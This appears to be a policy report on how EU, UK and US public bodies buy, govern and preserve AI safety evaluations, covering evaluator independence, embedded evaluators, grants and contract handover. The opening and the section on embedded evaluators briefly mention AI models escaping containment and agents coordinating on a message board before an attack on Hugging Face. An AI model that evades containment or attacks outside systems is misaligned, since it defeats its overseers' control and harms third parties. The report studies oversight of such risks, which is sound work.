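The AI Act's scientific panel has already influenced enforcement. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

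#### Conflicts of interest

During their term, members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others could reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, and reimburses members' travel. The regulation provides no fee for work that members begin themselves. A member who spends three weeks on an alert the Office didn't request would apparently not be paid, although an unexpected warning may be the most useful thing the panel can provide.

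*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), urged the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the panel. The Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts, but ICCL considered this impossible because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and university research. ICCL also warned that developers could challenge the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, and cited a successful challenge in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Act's separate advisory forum instead.

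A complete ban would be easier to defend in court, but it could exclude many of the people who know most about testing advanced models. Experts can also have a conflict of interest without taking money from developers. CAIS, an American safety research organisation, announced the appointment to the panel of one of its scientists, Mantas Mazeika, who contributed to WMDP, a widely cited benchmark for measuring and reducing malicious use (CAIS, 2026). If the panel had to compare such benchmarks, he would be among its best-informed members but would also be judging his own work.

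The rules focus less on ties to the Commission's contractors, and at least two panel members have such ties. Adam Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, which leads the CBRN lot, and Markus Anderljung is director of policy and research at GovAI, one of its subcontractors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter both signed, lists these affiliations. The panel is now planning its own work on CBRN risks and could advise on tests that Gleave's and Anderljung's organisations helped to build. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work, so it can give that task to other members.

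### Security conditions for British contractors

British contractors face security conditions even when they never handle an unreleased model. For its planned £19.5 million framework, DSIT required the basic Cyber Essentials standard and expected contractors to hold material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for government information that is below SECRET but needs extra care. A list of the dangerous tasks that a model can complete might well qualify for that label.

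They would also have to follow a detailed security plan. DSIT intended to release the plan only with the invitation to bid, so a small group deciding whether to look for partners could not yet work out the full cost.

Many security costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of small contracts. If certification, secure laptops and extra staff time cost £20,000, that would be 0.4% of a £5 million contract but almost a third of the £63,543 price of SaferAI's review. A group that wins several contracts can spread the cost across them, which gives existing suppliers an advantage over new ones.

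A public body can reduce this advantage by lending small contractors secure computers or letting them work in a government office. It can also divide the work, for example by having a university group write harmless practice tasks with ordinary security while a contractor with better security writes the dangerous ones and keeps the results.

### Scoring the evaluators that developers hire

The Code of Practice requires developers to have external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. The Code's text on the website AI Act Documents exempts a developer if its model is at least about as safe as a suitable existing one, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is an example of a reasonable search. A developer that finds nobody must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides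 whether the risk is acceptable.

The think tank interface had argued for almost the same rule, with a four-week search. It reasoned that new evaluation companies would enter the market if they could count on demand. It also wanted the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme, so that developers would feel confident sharing information with evaluators.

Under the Code, external evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, and forbids developers to store or analyse the test runs without the evaluators' permission. But it doesn't define "adequate" precisely, and the developer initially decides what access to provide.

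The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. That is probably true, so evaluators often depend on those teams for explanations. Evaluators who are afraid of losing the next contract may not press very hard when an explanation is inadequate.

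On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, explains that evaluators need knowledge of the risk and skill in testing, and must be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts responded positively to the proposal overall, but some had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

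Financial independence is hard to reduce to one number. Suppose evaluator A gets 30% of its income from one developer and the rest from governments, while evaluator B gets 10% from each of six developers. A depends more on a single developer and may find it harder to publish a damaging result about that developer. B could lose any one developer and keep 90% of its income, but it earns 60% from the industry as a whole, so it may be slower to criticise practices that all six share.

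Adding up the scores could hide a serious weakness. If qualification and independence are each scored out of ten, an excellent evaluator that the developer partly owns might score 9 and 2, and rank above one that scores 5 and 5. The AI Office could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each.

The organisations at the workshop also had a stake in the result. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought people with experience of high-quality evaluations or influential work on the subject, many of whom could later be scored themselves. They know what good testing requires, but they could benefit from criteria that newcomers can't meet, such as a long record of past evaluations. The workshop did not cover the requirements for panel members or independent experts, so a good score would not qualify an evaluator for either role.

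The AI Office could also judge evaluators by their work. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that an EU network of evaluators had reviewed outside assessments of AI models at a workshop that spring. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test even when the evaluator has impressive qualifications. However, the field is small, so reviewers may be assessing a competitor or a future partner.

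### Shared suppliers

The same few organisations work for several public bodies, and some also work with developers. Anthropic's safety report on its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, describes virology tasks developed with SecureBio and Deloitte, both of which have won government contracts for biological tests.

| Organisation | Work for public bodies | Other connections |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | EU CBRN lot, review of AISI's methods | Has its own risk-modelling method |
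| SecureBio | EU CBRN lot, biological tests for CAISI | Virology tasks with Anthropic |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology tests for AISI | Virology tasks with Anthropic |
| FAR.AI | EU CBRN lot (lead), EU manipulation lot | Chief executive is on the EU panel |
| GovAI | EU CBRN lot | Director of policy is on the EU panel |

The table is incomplete, since four of the Commission's lead contractors are unknown and a contractor's work for developers may be confidential.

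Sharing suppliers has practical advantages for public bodies. SaferAI, for example, has seen how one government assesses risk while helping another to do so. Confidentiality rules will limit how much it can reuse, but they are hard to apply to general skills. A group with several customers can also keep its specialists employed when one contract ends, and it risks less by telling a customer something unwelcome.

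Governments that use the same evaluator may share its mistakes. Suppose two governments use different evaluators, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, both governments miss it 4% of the time. If both governments use the same evaluator and the same tests, both miss it 20% of the time. Different evaluators often read the same research and use the same software, so the figure for two separate evaluators is probably between 4% and 20%.

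Work for developers creates a more direct conflict of interest. An evaluator that hopes for another contract from a developer has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. But this work is one of the few ways to gain experience with unreleased models. A government that refused to hire anyone who had done it would get testers who were more independent but probably less skilled.

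A public body can manage much of this through the contract. It can require contractors to disclose their work for developers, and bar them from working on any model they have already tested for its developer. It can also pay another group to repeat the most important tests. Spending €90,000 on this would take 5% of the CBRN lot's budget.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators can study how a company trains and supervises its models as well as the finished product. If any had been monitoring OpenAI's internal tests in May 2026, they might have asked about the agents' message board weeks before the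 attack on Hugging Face.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Under these conditions, the company should not own the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it or make payment depend on what it finds. The company should also protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

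Under the letter's proposals, a company could remove information from a report only temporarily and for limited reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Companies would also use several evaluating organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Gleave and Anderljung signed in a personal capacity, as did people from SaferAI and SecureBio. Their organisations could benefit from more demand for this work, although the conditions would restrict their other business with the companies.

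In October, Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four organisations fits the letter's call for a range of views. Delays could matter a great deal, because a warning published a month after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

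Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic agreed to let it in. If the two disagree about what METR may see, METR can complain publicly or leave, but it can't order Anthropic to give it access. The Commission could order access to a model under Article 92, but only for an evaluation that meets the Act's conditions.

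The AI Office wants the January workshop to discuss such disputes, along with what evaluators should be able to see and publish. One suggestion is for reports to show where a company has removed something and whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company removed a customer's name or the most worrying result.

The workshop may also consider rotating evaluators and requiring them to wait before they take certain other jobs. Someone who spends two years alongside a company's engineers may start to see problems as the engineers do. But frequent rotation wastes expertise. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the company's systems, that takes up half of a six-month placement but only an eighth of a two-year one.

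Embedded work can also make it harder for the Commission to appoint an evaluator. Before appointing an independent expert, the Commission must consider contractual relationships that are current or ended within the previous 12 months, and these probably include an agreement with a developer. METR's staff at Anthropic could therefore face objections if the Commission wanted them to evaluate an Anthropic model, even though they may be among the outsiders who know the company's systems best.

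The scientific panel raises similar questions. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, was among the METR investigators who worked at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The 2025 regulation restricts a member's own contracts with developers but does not specify when an employer's agreement counts. The Commission could settle this in published guidance before the panel takes its first sensitive cases. It could also ask people with inside experience to help plan an evaluation, and appoint someone without ties to the developer to carry it out.

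## Work obtained through agreements, grants and joint tests

METR's staff work inside Anthropic under an agreement with the company, and public bodies get access to most unreleased models on similar terms. Public bodies also use agreements to develop tests with companies, and grants to pay for research that would be hard to specify in a contract. In return, a public body may give up some control over what the work covers, who owns the results or who can publish them.

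### American agreements with developers

CAISI began signing agreements with developers when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what two parties intend to do but which courts usually won't enforce. Under these memoranda, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

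Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not give the legal form of the new agreements and mentions no payment by either side.

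CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so it can measure what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. RAND's cyber trial for AISI could not separate the two.

Specialists from other parts of the government can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. According to NIST, it had members from more than 10 agencies in May 2026. These agencies include the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so a weapons specialist could judge whether a model's answer is dangerous without explaining the reason to the developer.

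Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer could respond to a harsh report by cooperating less on its next model. NIST's announcement does not explain who decides whether to publish a result.

CAISI can test models that anyone can download without an agreement. It did so with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and NIST lists that assessment on its website. But by August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

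### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

CAISI also makes agreements with organisations that build tests. In February 2025 it announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with Scale AI, a company that sells testing services and training data. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but can't pay its partner.

The first result took 20 months. Scale announced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

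Earlier chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem consists of realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the sampling error on that score is about four percentage points either way, so the gap between the best and typical models is unlikely to be due to chance.

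The models did worse on safeguards than on chemistry. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The scores don't show how much a novice could do with the answers, which would take an uplift study to measure.

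Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, stressed that no model had been exposed to the questions before. But Scale has now tested about 30 models on them, so some questions may have leaked. Meta, a model developer, also bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement. The government could end up testing Meta and its competitors with questions from a company that Meta partly owns.

A CRADA costs the public body little, but the partner needs a reason other than payment to do the work. Scale gets publicity and a chance to show what it could do in other fields. Fenkell offered to build similar tests in any field the government cares about. A subject that matters to the government but has no commercial appeal would probably need a paid contract.

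### Paid work through ordering agreements

NIST does buy some tests. In 2025 it held an open competition, described in its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), for work on models' chemical and biological abilities. It planned to sign several basic ordering agreements. Much like the arrangements behind British call-offs, these set the terms for later purchases, but NIST doesn't have to buy anything until it places an order.

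NIST warned bidders that it did not yet have all the approvals required under President Trump's order on cutting government costs. It said it could cancel if it did not get them, and that it would not pay bidders for their proposals.

On 14 August 2025 NIST chose five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The first period ran until 17 August 2026, and NIST could extend it by a year up to four times. NIST set a ceiling of $3 million but did not make clear whether the five suppliers share it. They probably do, because five separate ceilings would total $15 million, one and a half times CAISI's annual budget. If NIST used all the extensions, a shared ceiling would average $600,000 a year.

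The ceiling is a poor guide to how much work NIST has ordered. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry on a website that tracks US contracts, lists one order placed with SecureBio, worth $331,800 and effective from 17 October 2025. That would pay for about two researchers for a year. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the award a research and development contract.

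Signature Science (2025) announced its own selection four days after SecureBio's order took effect. The company offers laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming for threats to people, livestock and crops, but it did not mention an order in its announcement. A company can truthfully announce an agreement like this before earning anything from it.

An ordering agreement gives NIST close control over the specification because NIST can define each piece of work when it is needed. NIST can also choose from five suppliers, two of which, Deloitte and SecureBio, have similar work from other public bodies.

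### CAISI's budget and leadership

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in its last budget. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISI got $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked their colleagues to fund NIST's AI work fully. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for contracts or computing. Searches up to December 2026 found no published figure for the number of CAISI staff.

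In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

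Some critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please AI companies. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Kratsios had already told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

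### British research grants

Grants suit questions that a public body can't yet turn into a specification. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses its Systemic AI Safety Grants to support research on protecting hospitals, power networks, courts and other systems that increasingly depend on AI. In its guide for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, AISI said it wanted outside ideas and hoped to fund groups it knew little about.

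The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes an £8.5 million programme, with £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects. Each project could receive up to £200,000.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the selection. More than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The guide had allowed some random selection in drawing up the shortlist, a reasonable way to choose between applications that reviewers rate about equally. About one applicant in 15 succeeded, slightly better odds than the 18 bidders had for AISI's cyber and autonomy contract.

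The winning projects are much more varied than the work in AISI's contracts. A researcher at Nottingham is studying how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is working on AI in dangerous industries. At Oxford, one team is looking at the safety of agents that operate computers, and another is applying a philosophical theory of hard choices to AI, which a government department would probably not have written a specification for.

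In return, AISI lets grant recipients own what they produce, but they must make every reasonable effort to share it with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence. This works well for a method of investigating incidents, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it, but badly for a test that has to stay private.

AISI also had less control over the results than it would under a service contract. Its staff kept in regular contact with the researchers, who had to attend meetings and present unfinished work. But AISI's main measures of success for the first phase were whether it found promising subjects for larger grants and whether the researchers developed a shared understanding of the field. The announcement of the winners promised "crucial insights" over the following 12 months but listed no deliverables. Anyone looking for the outputs will probably have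 to search the publications of 20 teams.

The £5 million Challenge Fund, which AISI launched after changing its name in 2025, also offers up to £200,000 per project. UKAuthority reports that AISI promised a decision within 12 weeks of each application. AISI says it first planned to pay when a project ended, but switched to monthly payments after hearing from applicants. Under the original plan, a small charity with a year-long project would have had to cover a year's salaries before receiving any money.

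AISI can also fund research with money from outside organisations. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round of its Alignment Project supported work in eight countries, at an average of £450,000 per project. The Canadian and Australian institutes backed it, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the first round. Such contributions pay for far more research than AISI could afford alone, but they give it a reason to avoid subjects that its donors would find awkward. AISI could reduce that pressure by keeping donors out of project selection.

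### The fund for buying evaluations

AISI's evaluation fund fell somewhere between a grant, where researchers propose the work, and a contract, where the public body specifies it. DSIT hired Smarter Society to run the fund under a £2.3 million contract that lasted just over five months, until 31 March 2025. It had allowed for up to £5.3 million.

The money probably includes payments to the people who wrote the tests, because spending it all on administration would come to more than £14,000 a day. The notice doesn't separate the two amounts or name anyone who received money from the fund, so outsiders can't tell how many tests AISI got or what each one cost.

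During the same months, AISI ran a bounty programme for tests of autonomous AI. People first sent in ideas, and AISI paid the successful applicants. It extended the deadline for ideas to 14 December because interest was higher than expected. The dates and purpose fit the evaluation fund, though DSIT's notice does not mention the bounty. If the fund paid for it, AISI and Smarter Society had 107 days to choose the ideas, get the tests built, check them and pay for them before the contract ended.

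A bounty can be cheap for the public body because entrants carry much of the risk. Suppose 40 groups each spend £5,000 worth of time on a test, and AISI buys the best ten for £10,000 each. The groups have spent £200,000 worth of time in total, AISI pays £100,000, and 30 groups get nothing. AISI avoided some of this waste by asking for an idea before a finished test.

AISI also offered to license tools that help agents perform better. The maker of a licensed tool normally keeps ownership and can sell the same tool to others, which suits a public body that only needs to use it. If a test had to stay secret, AISI would want to own the questions or at least stop the writer from selling them to a developer.

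### Joint tests among national institutes

Governments can also divide the work among themselves. In February 2025, members of an international network of AI institutes tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages. Singapore's institute led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

They tested two models that anyone can download, in ten languages ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and also tried to jailbreak the models. Both people and a language model marked the answers.

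The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The reliability of the grading also varied, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. If an automatic grader recognises 95% of the English refusals but only 75% of the Telugu ones, the model will appear to refuse 76% of requests in English and 60% in Telugu, a gap caused entirely by the grader.

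People who speak the language can catch this kind of mistake, and a network of countries can find such speakers more easily than one contractor can. The participants recommended translations that reflect local culture, clearer instructions for human markers and more thorough checks on the instructions given to automatic graders. In a later exercise on AI agents, the network divided the work by subject. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests on cyber security.

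Joint testing is harder when the models or the tests are secret. A developer that trusts one institute with an unreleased model may not trust nine. Each extra participant also makes a leak more likely. If each of nine institutes independently had a 2% chance of leaking a private test, the chance of at least one leak would be 17%. It is therefore easiest to start with public models and shared methods, and institutes can keep their most sensitive questions private.

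### Choosing a route

The table compares the routes, using the cases above where a typical figure isn't available.

| Route | Payment | Speed | Specification | Access to models | Ownership | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Public body pays for the work | About two weeks to five months to award at AISI | Public body sets it | Public models, others with the developer's consent | Contract decides | Contract decides |
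| Agreement with a developer | None announced by CAISI | Depends on negotiation | Both sides agree it | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Agreement decides | CAISI has published little |
| CRADA | No federal money for the partner | 20 months to the first test with Scale | Both sides agree it | Not automatic | Agreement decides | Scale announced the results |
| Grant | Up to £200,000 per project in two AISI programmes | 12 weeks to a decision in the Challenge Fund | Researcher proposes it | Not automatic | Researcher, under the Systemic Safety terms | Researcher must share results, under the same terms |
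| Bounty | Public body pays for successful entries | About 15 weeks at most, if the evaluation fund paid for AISI's bounty | Public body sets the subject, entrant proposes the test | Not needed to write a test | Sale or licence | Best kept private if it is a test |
| Joint test | Institutes contribute staff and computing | Depends on all the participants | Participants agree it | Easiest with public models | Participants agree it | Usually a joint report |

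Only the agreements with developers provide early access to models, but they give the developer the most influence. Grants produce the widest range of ideas, but AISI may not be able to use many of them directly. A public body that knows exactly what it needs will usually do better with a contract.

An agency can also use work obtained by one route to check the results of another. Scale both built DualChem and tested the models with it, so an independent check of the questions would be worthwhile. NIST already has ordering agreements with five suppliers of chemical and biological tests. If one of these suppliers spent half an hour on each of the 600 questions, at $200 an hour, the check would cost $60,000, less than a fifth of SecureBio's first order.

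## What remains when a contract ends

One supplier can check another's chemistry questions only if the public body has the questions, the answers and the right to share them. The public body needs these materials even more after the original supplier leaves. Suppose a cyber contractor finishes its work for the AI Office in December 2028, and a developer releases a worrying model two months later. Officials can test the model only if they still have the tasks, working software, permission to use both, and someone who knows how to run the tests.

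| What has to survive | What secures it |
|---|---|
| Rights to the results | Ownership of new work and a lasting licence for older material |
| Working code | Source code and instructions as listed deliverables, and a trial run by someone else before the final payment |
| Private test items | Written confidentiality markings, limits on reuse, and rules on the contractor's copies |
| Raw data | Complete records of test runs and anonymised study data as listed deliverables |
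| Records of choices | A log of what the contractor tried, what it rejected and why |
| People who can use all this | Officials who learn to run the tests during the contract, and paid help with the handover |

### Who owns the work

EU institutions use similar standard terms when they buy services. One example is *Service Contract* (2025), a draft that the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, prepared for hiring an insurance broker. The AI Office can adapt such terms to AI testing through a contract's special conditions.

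Under these terms, the EU permanently owns whatever the contractor and its subcontractors create for the contract. Ownership passes when officials approve the delivered work. For software, ownership covers manuals, preparatory material and the source code, the version programmers can read and edit. The draft also lets the EU body give the code to another company to modify.

Ownership is of little use without the files. Suppose a contractor writes 400 hacking tasks, discards 100 as too easy and delivers 300. It is unclear whether the EU would own the discarded 100, since ownership depends on delivery and approval. Either way, the AI Office wouldn't have them, and easy tasks are useful for checking that a new set-up works. The specification should therefore list discarded tasks among the deliverables.

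Contractors also bring material they already own. The UK Government's *IPR Guidance Note* calls this existing or background intellectual property and gives the example of a transport model that a contractor owned before its contract began. The EU doesn't normally acquire such material, but it gets a free, irrevocable licence to use it for as long as the intellectual property rights last.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test would probably fall into this category. The AI Office could keep using the test after the contract ended, but the licence is non-exclusive, so SecureBio could also offer the test to developers. If SecureBio combined 200 of its old questions with 100 new ones, the Commission would own only the new ones. It could be sure of keeping only those private, so it would need to know which they were.

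The contractor must list all such earlier rights by the time it sends its final invoice. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Framework Service Contract* (2024), a draft for producing annual reports, has the same deadline. That deadline is late for a set of tests, because an official who finds a restriction then has little time to replace the affected questions. The AI Office could ask for the list with every delivery instead.

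British buyers can choose between several arrangements for owning or licensing new work. Under one option in GCA's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)*, the buyer owns all new work, and the supplier can use it only to carry out the contract. Each side keeps what it already owned. Other contracts give the buyer only a licence to new work. In the UK Government's *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), that licence continues after the contract ends, and the buyer can extend it to a new contractor that agrees to confidentiality terms.

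### Secrets, data and reasons

The EU's confidentiality terms protect only information that one side has identified in writing as confidential. That protection lasts as long as the information stays confidential, even years after the contract ends. Officials and contractors therefore need to mark test questions, draft thresholds and lists of a model's weaknesses as confidential from the start. An unmarked spreadsheet of answers might have no protection under these terms, though the EU could still use its ownership rights to stop the contractor from publishing it.

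The audit rules make it harder to keep tests secret. A contractor must keep all original documents for five years after the final payment so that auditors can inspect them. If the Commission made that payment in early 2029, private test questions might stay on the contractor's computers until 2034. The Commission could ask the contractor to move the questions to secure offline storage as soon as the work ends, and to record who opens them.

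Raw data lets officials answer questions the contractor didn't think of. If an uplift study's final report gives only an average effect of 12 percentage points, nobody can later find out whether the AI model helped novices more than experts. A table with one row per participant would show this. It should leave out names and include each person's group, earlier experience and progress through the task. The EU's terms on personal data let the public body choose whether the contractor returns or deletes the data when the retention period ends.

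Records of choices are the easiest item to lose, because nobody needs them while the people who made the choices are still around. Suppose a workshop sets a threshold of €10 million of extra damage a year. Two of its eight experts wanted €2 million, and the others preferred the higher figure only because data on small attacks was poor. Without a record of this, an official in 2029 wouldn't know to look at the threshold again if the data had improved. The duty to keep documents won't help if nobody wrote down the reasons, so a log of choices and reasons has to be a deliverable.

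### Handover before the final payment

Under the European External Action Service's terms, a contractor must help transfer the work to a new contractor or to the public body's own staff. It must supply information, documents and files at no extra charge, unless the help requires substantial additional resources. This duty appears in the clause on terminating a contract, so a contractor whose three-year contract has expired could argue that it doesn't apply. The AI Office can avoid the argument by putting a transition plan in the tender specification.

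The public body and the contractor can amend the contract only until both have met all their obligations, and an amendment must not change the original conditions of the competition. If an official discovers a year later that a manual is missing, the public body may have to pay for a new contract.

The final payment gives the buyer its best chance to get everything it ordered. Officials normally have 30 days from the invoice to approve the work and pay, and can suspend that period if something is missing. The draft contract for the insurance broker then gives the contractor five days to make corrections. That may be enough time to correct a market survey, but not to repair a faulty server in a simulated company network. The standard terms also allow a buyer to require a bank guarantee of up to 10% of the price, which it holds until after delivery in case faults appear. For the Commission's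 CBRN lot, the guarantee could be as much as €180,000 if the price equals the full budget. The insurance contract doesn't use this option.

A good way to check a handover is to give the files to someone who didn't work on the project and ask them to run a test on a clean computer. Each time they have to call the contractor for help, there is at least one gap in the instructions. Two people could check all five risk areas, spending a week on each, at a total cost of about €35,000, based on the €150,000 per person per year assumed earlier.

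In Britain, the help a buyer can expect depends on which standard contract it uses. The UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2025) is meant for complex services worth more than about £20 million. Its guidance covers the transfer of assets, help with the next competition, and software escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. All the AISI contracts described here are worth less than that.

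The UK Government's *The Mid-Tier Contract* describes fixed core terms for smaller purchases, with optional schedules that include one on exit management. One contract on the government's Contracts Finder site marks the exit schedule "Not Used". Omitting the schedule may be sensible for a one-off report, but it would be risky for a buyer of test software.

A departing contractor may also want to bid for the next contract, which gives it a reason to keep useful knowledge to itself. It may learn about the buyer's plans during the handover. An update to the UK Government's *Mid-Tier Contract* (2025) added a template for an "ethical wall" agreement to the exit schedule. Such agreements typically separate staff who have sensitive information from colleagues who could use it to gain an advantage, such as those writing a new bid.

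### Why a finished test loses value

Even a perfect handover preserves a test only as it was when it was delivered. Models keep improving, and once they all get nearly full marks, the test no longer shows which is better. If one model solves 94 of 100 tasks and another solves 97, the difference could easily be luck. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network may be approaching this point, since the best model in its published results already finished it in six of ten attempts.

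Leaks also raise scores. Each additional run, contractor or developer makes it more likely that a private task will end up in a model's training data, so the more often officials use a test, the sooner it stops being useful.

The software around the model changes too. Suppose model A scores 60% in 2027. The following year, the AI Office installs a better agent framework and tests model B, which scores 75%. If model A would score 72% with the new framework, only three of the 15 percentage points come from the change of model. Officials might attribute all 15 to the model unless they run model A again with the new framework, which they can do only if they still have access to it.

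Developers often withdraw old models, so continued access to them isn't guaranteed. A public body can partly protect itself by downloading a few open models and keeping copies. If a stored model's score rises from 40% to 50%, the increase must come from the software, the testers' methods or chance, because the model hasn't changed. Better elicitation, for example, can raise the score, and officials who relied on the old score may need to reconsider a decision.

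Tests can also stop working. A task may depend on a website that has closed or a software package that no longer installs. Suppose that each year a fifth of a test's remaining tasks leak, break or become too easy. After three years without maintenance, about half would still be useful (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

### Sixty test runs a year

Keeping tests current takes regular work, and the amount is easy to underestimate. If four developers each release three models a year, testing every model in five risk areas takes 60 test runs a year. If the AI Office also updates the software for each area once a year and reruns each developer's latest model to keep the results comparable, that adds another 20.

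| Yearly upkeep, with invented costs | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80 runs at €10,000 | €800,000 |
| Staff time | 80 runs at 6 days each, or about 2.2 people | €330,000 |
| New tasks | A fifth of 100 tasks in each of 5 areas, at €2,000 each | €200,000 |
| **Total** | | **€1.33 million** |

This sum is more than two fifths of the roughly €3 million a year that the Commission's six-lot tender provides, and it doesn't cover new risk models or studies with people. If developers released six models a year instead of three, the runs would rise from 80 to 140. The Office could save money by giving most models only a cheap first test, but it would still have to maintain the expensive tests for the models that needed them.

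The staff time is small compared with the rest. Two or three people could do the work, but they would need to understand five subjects well enough to notice when a result looked wrong. In practice, a larger group would probably spend part of its time on it.

### Open-source tools

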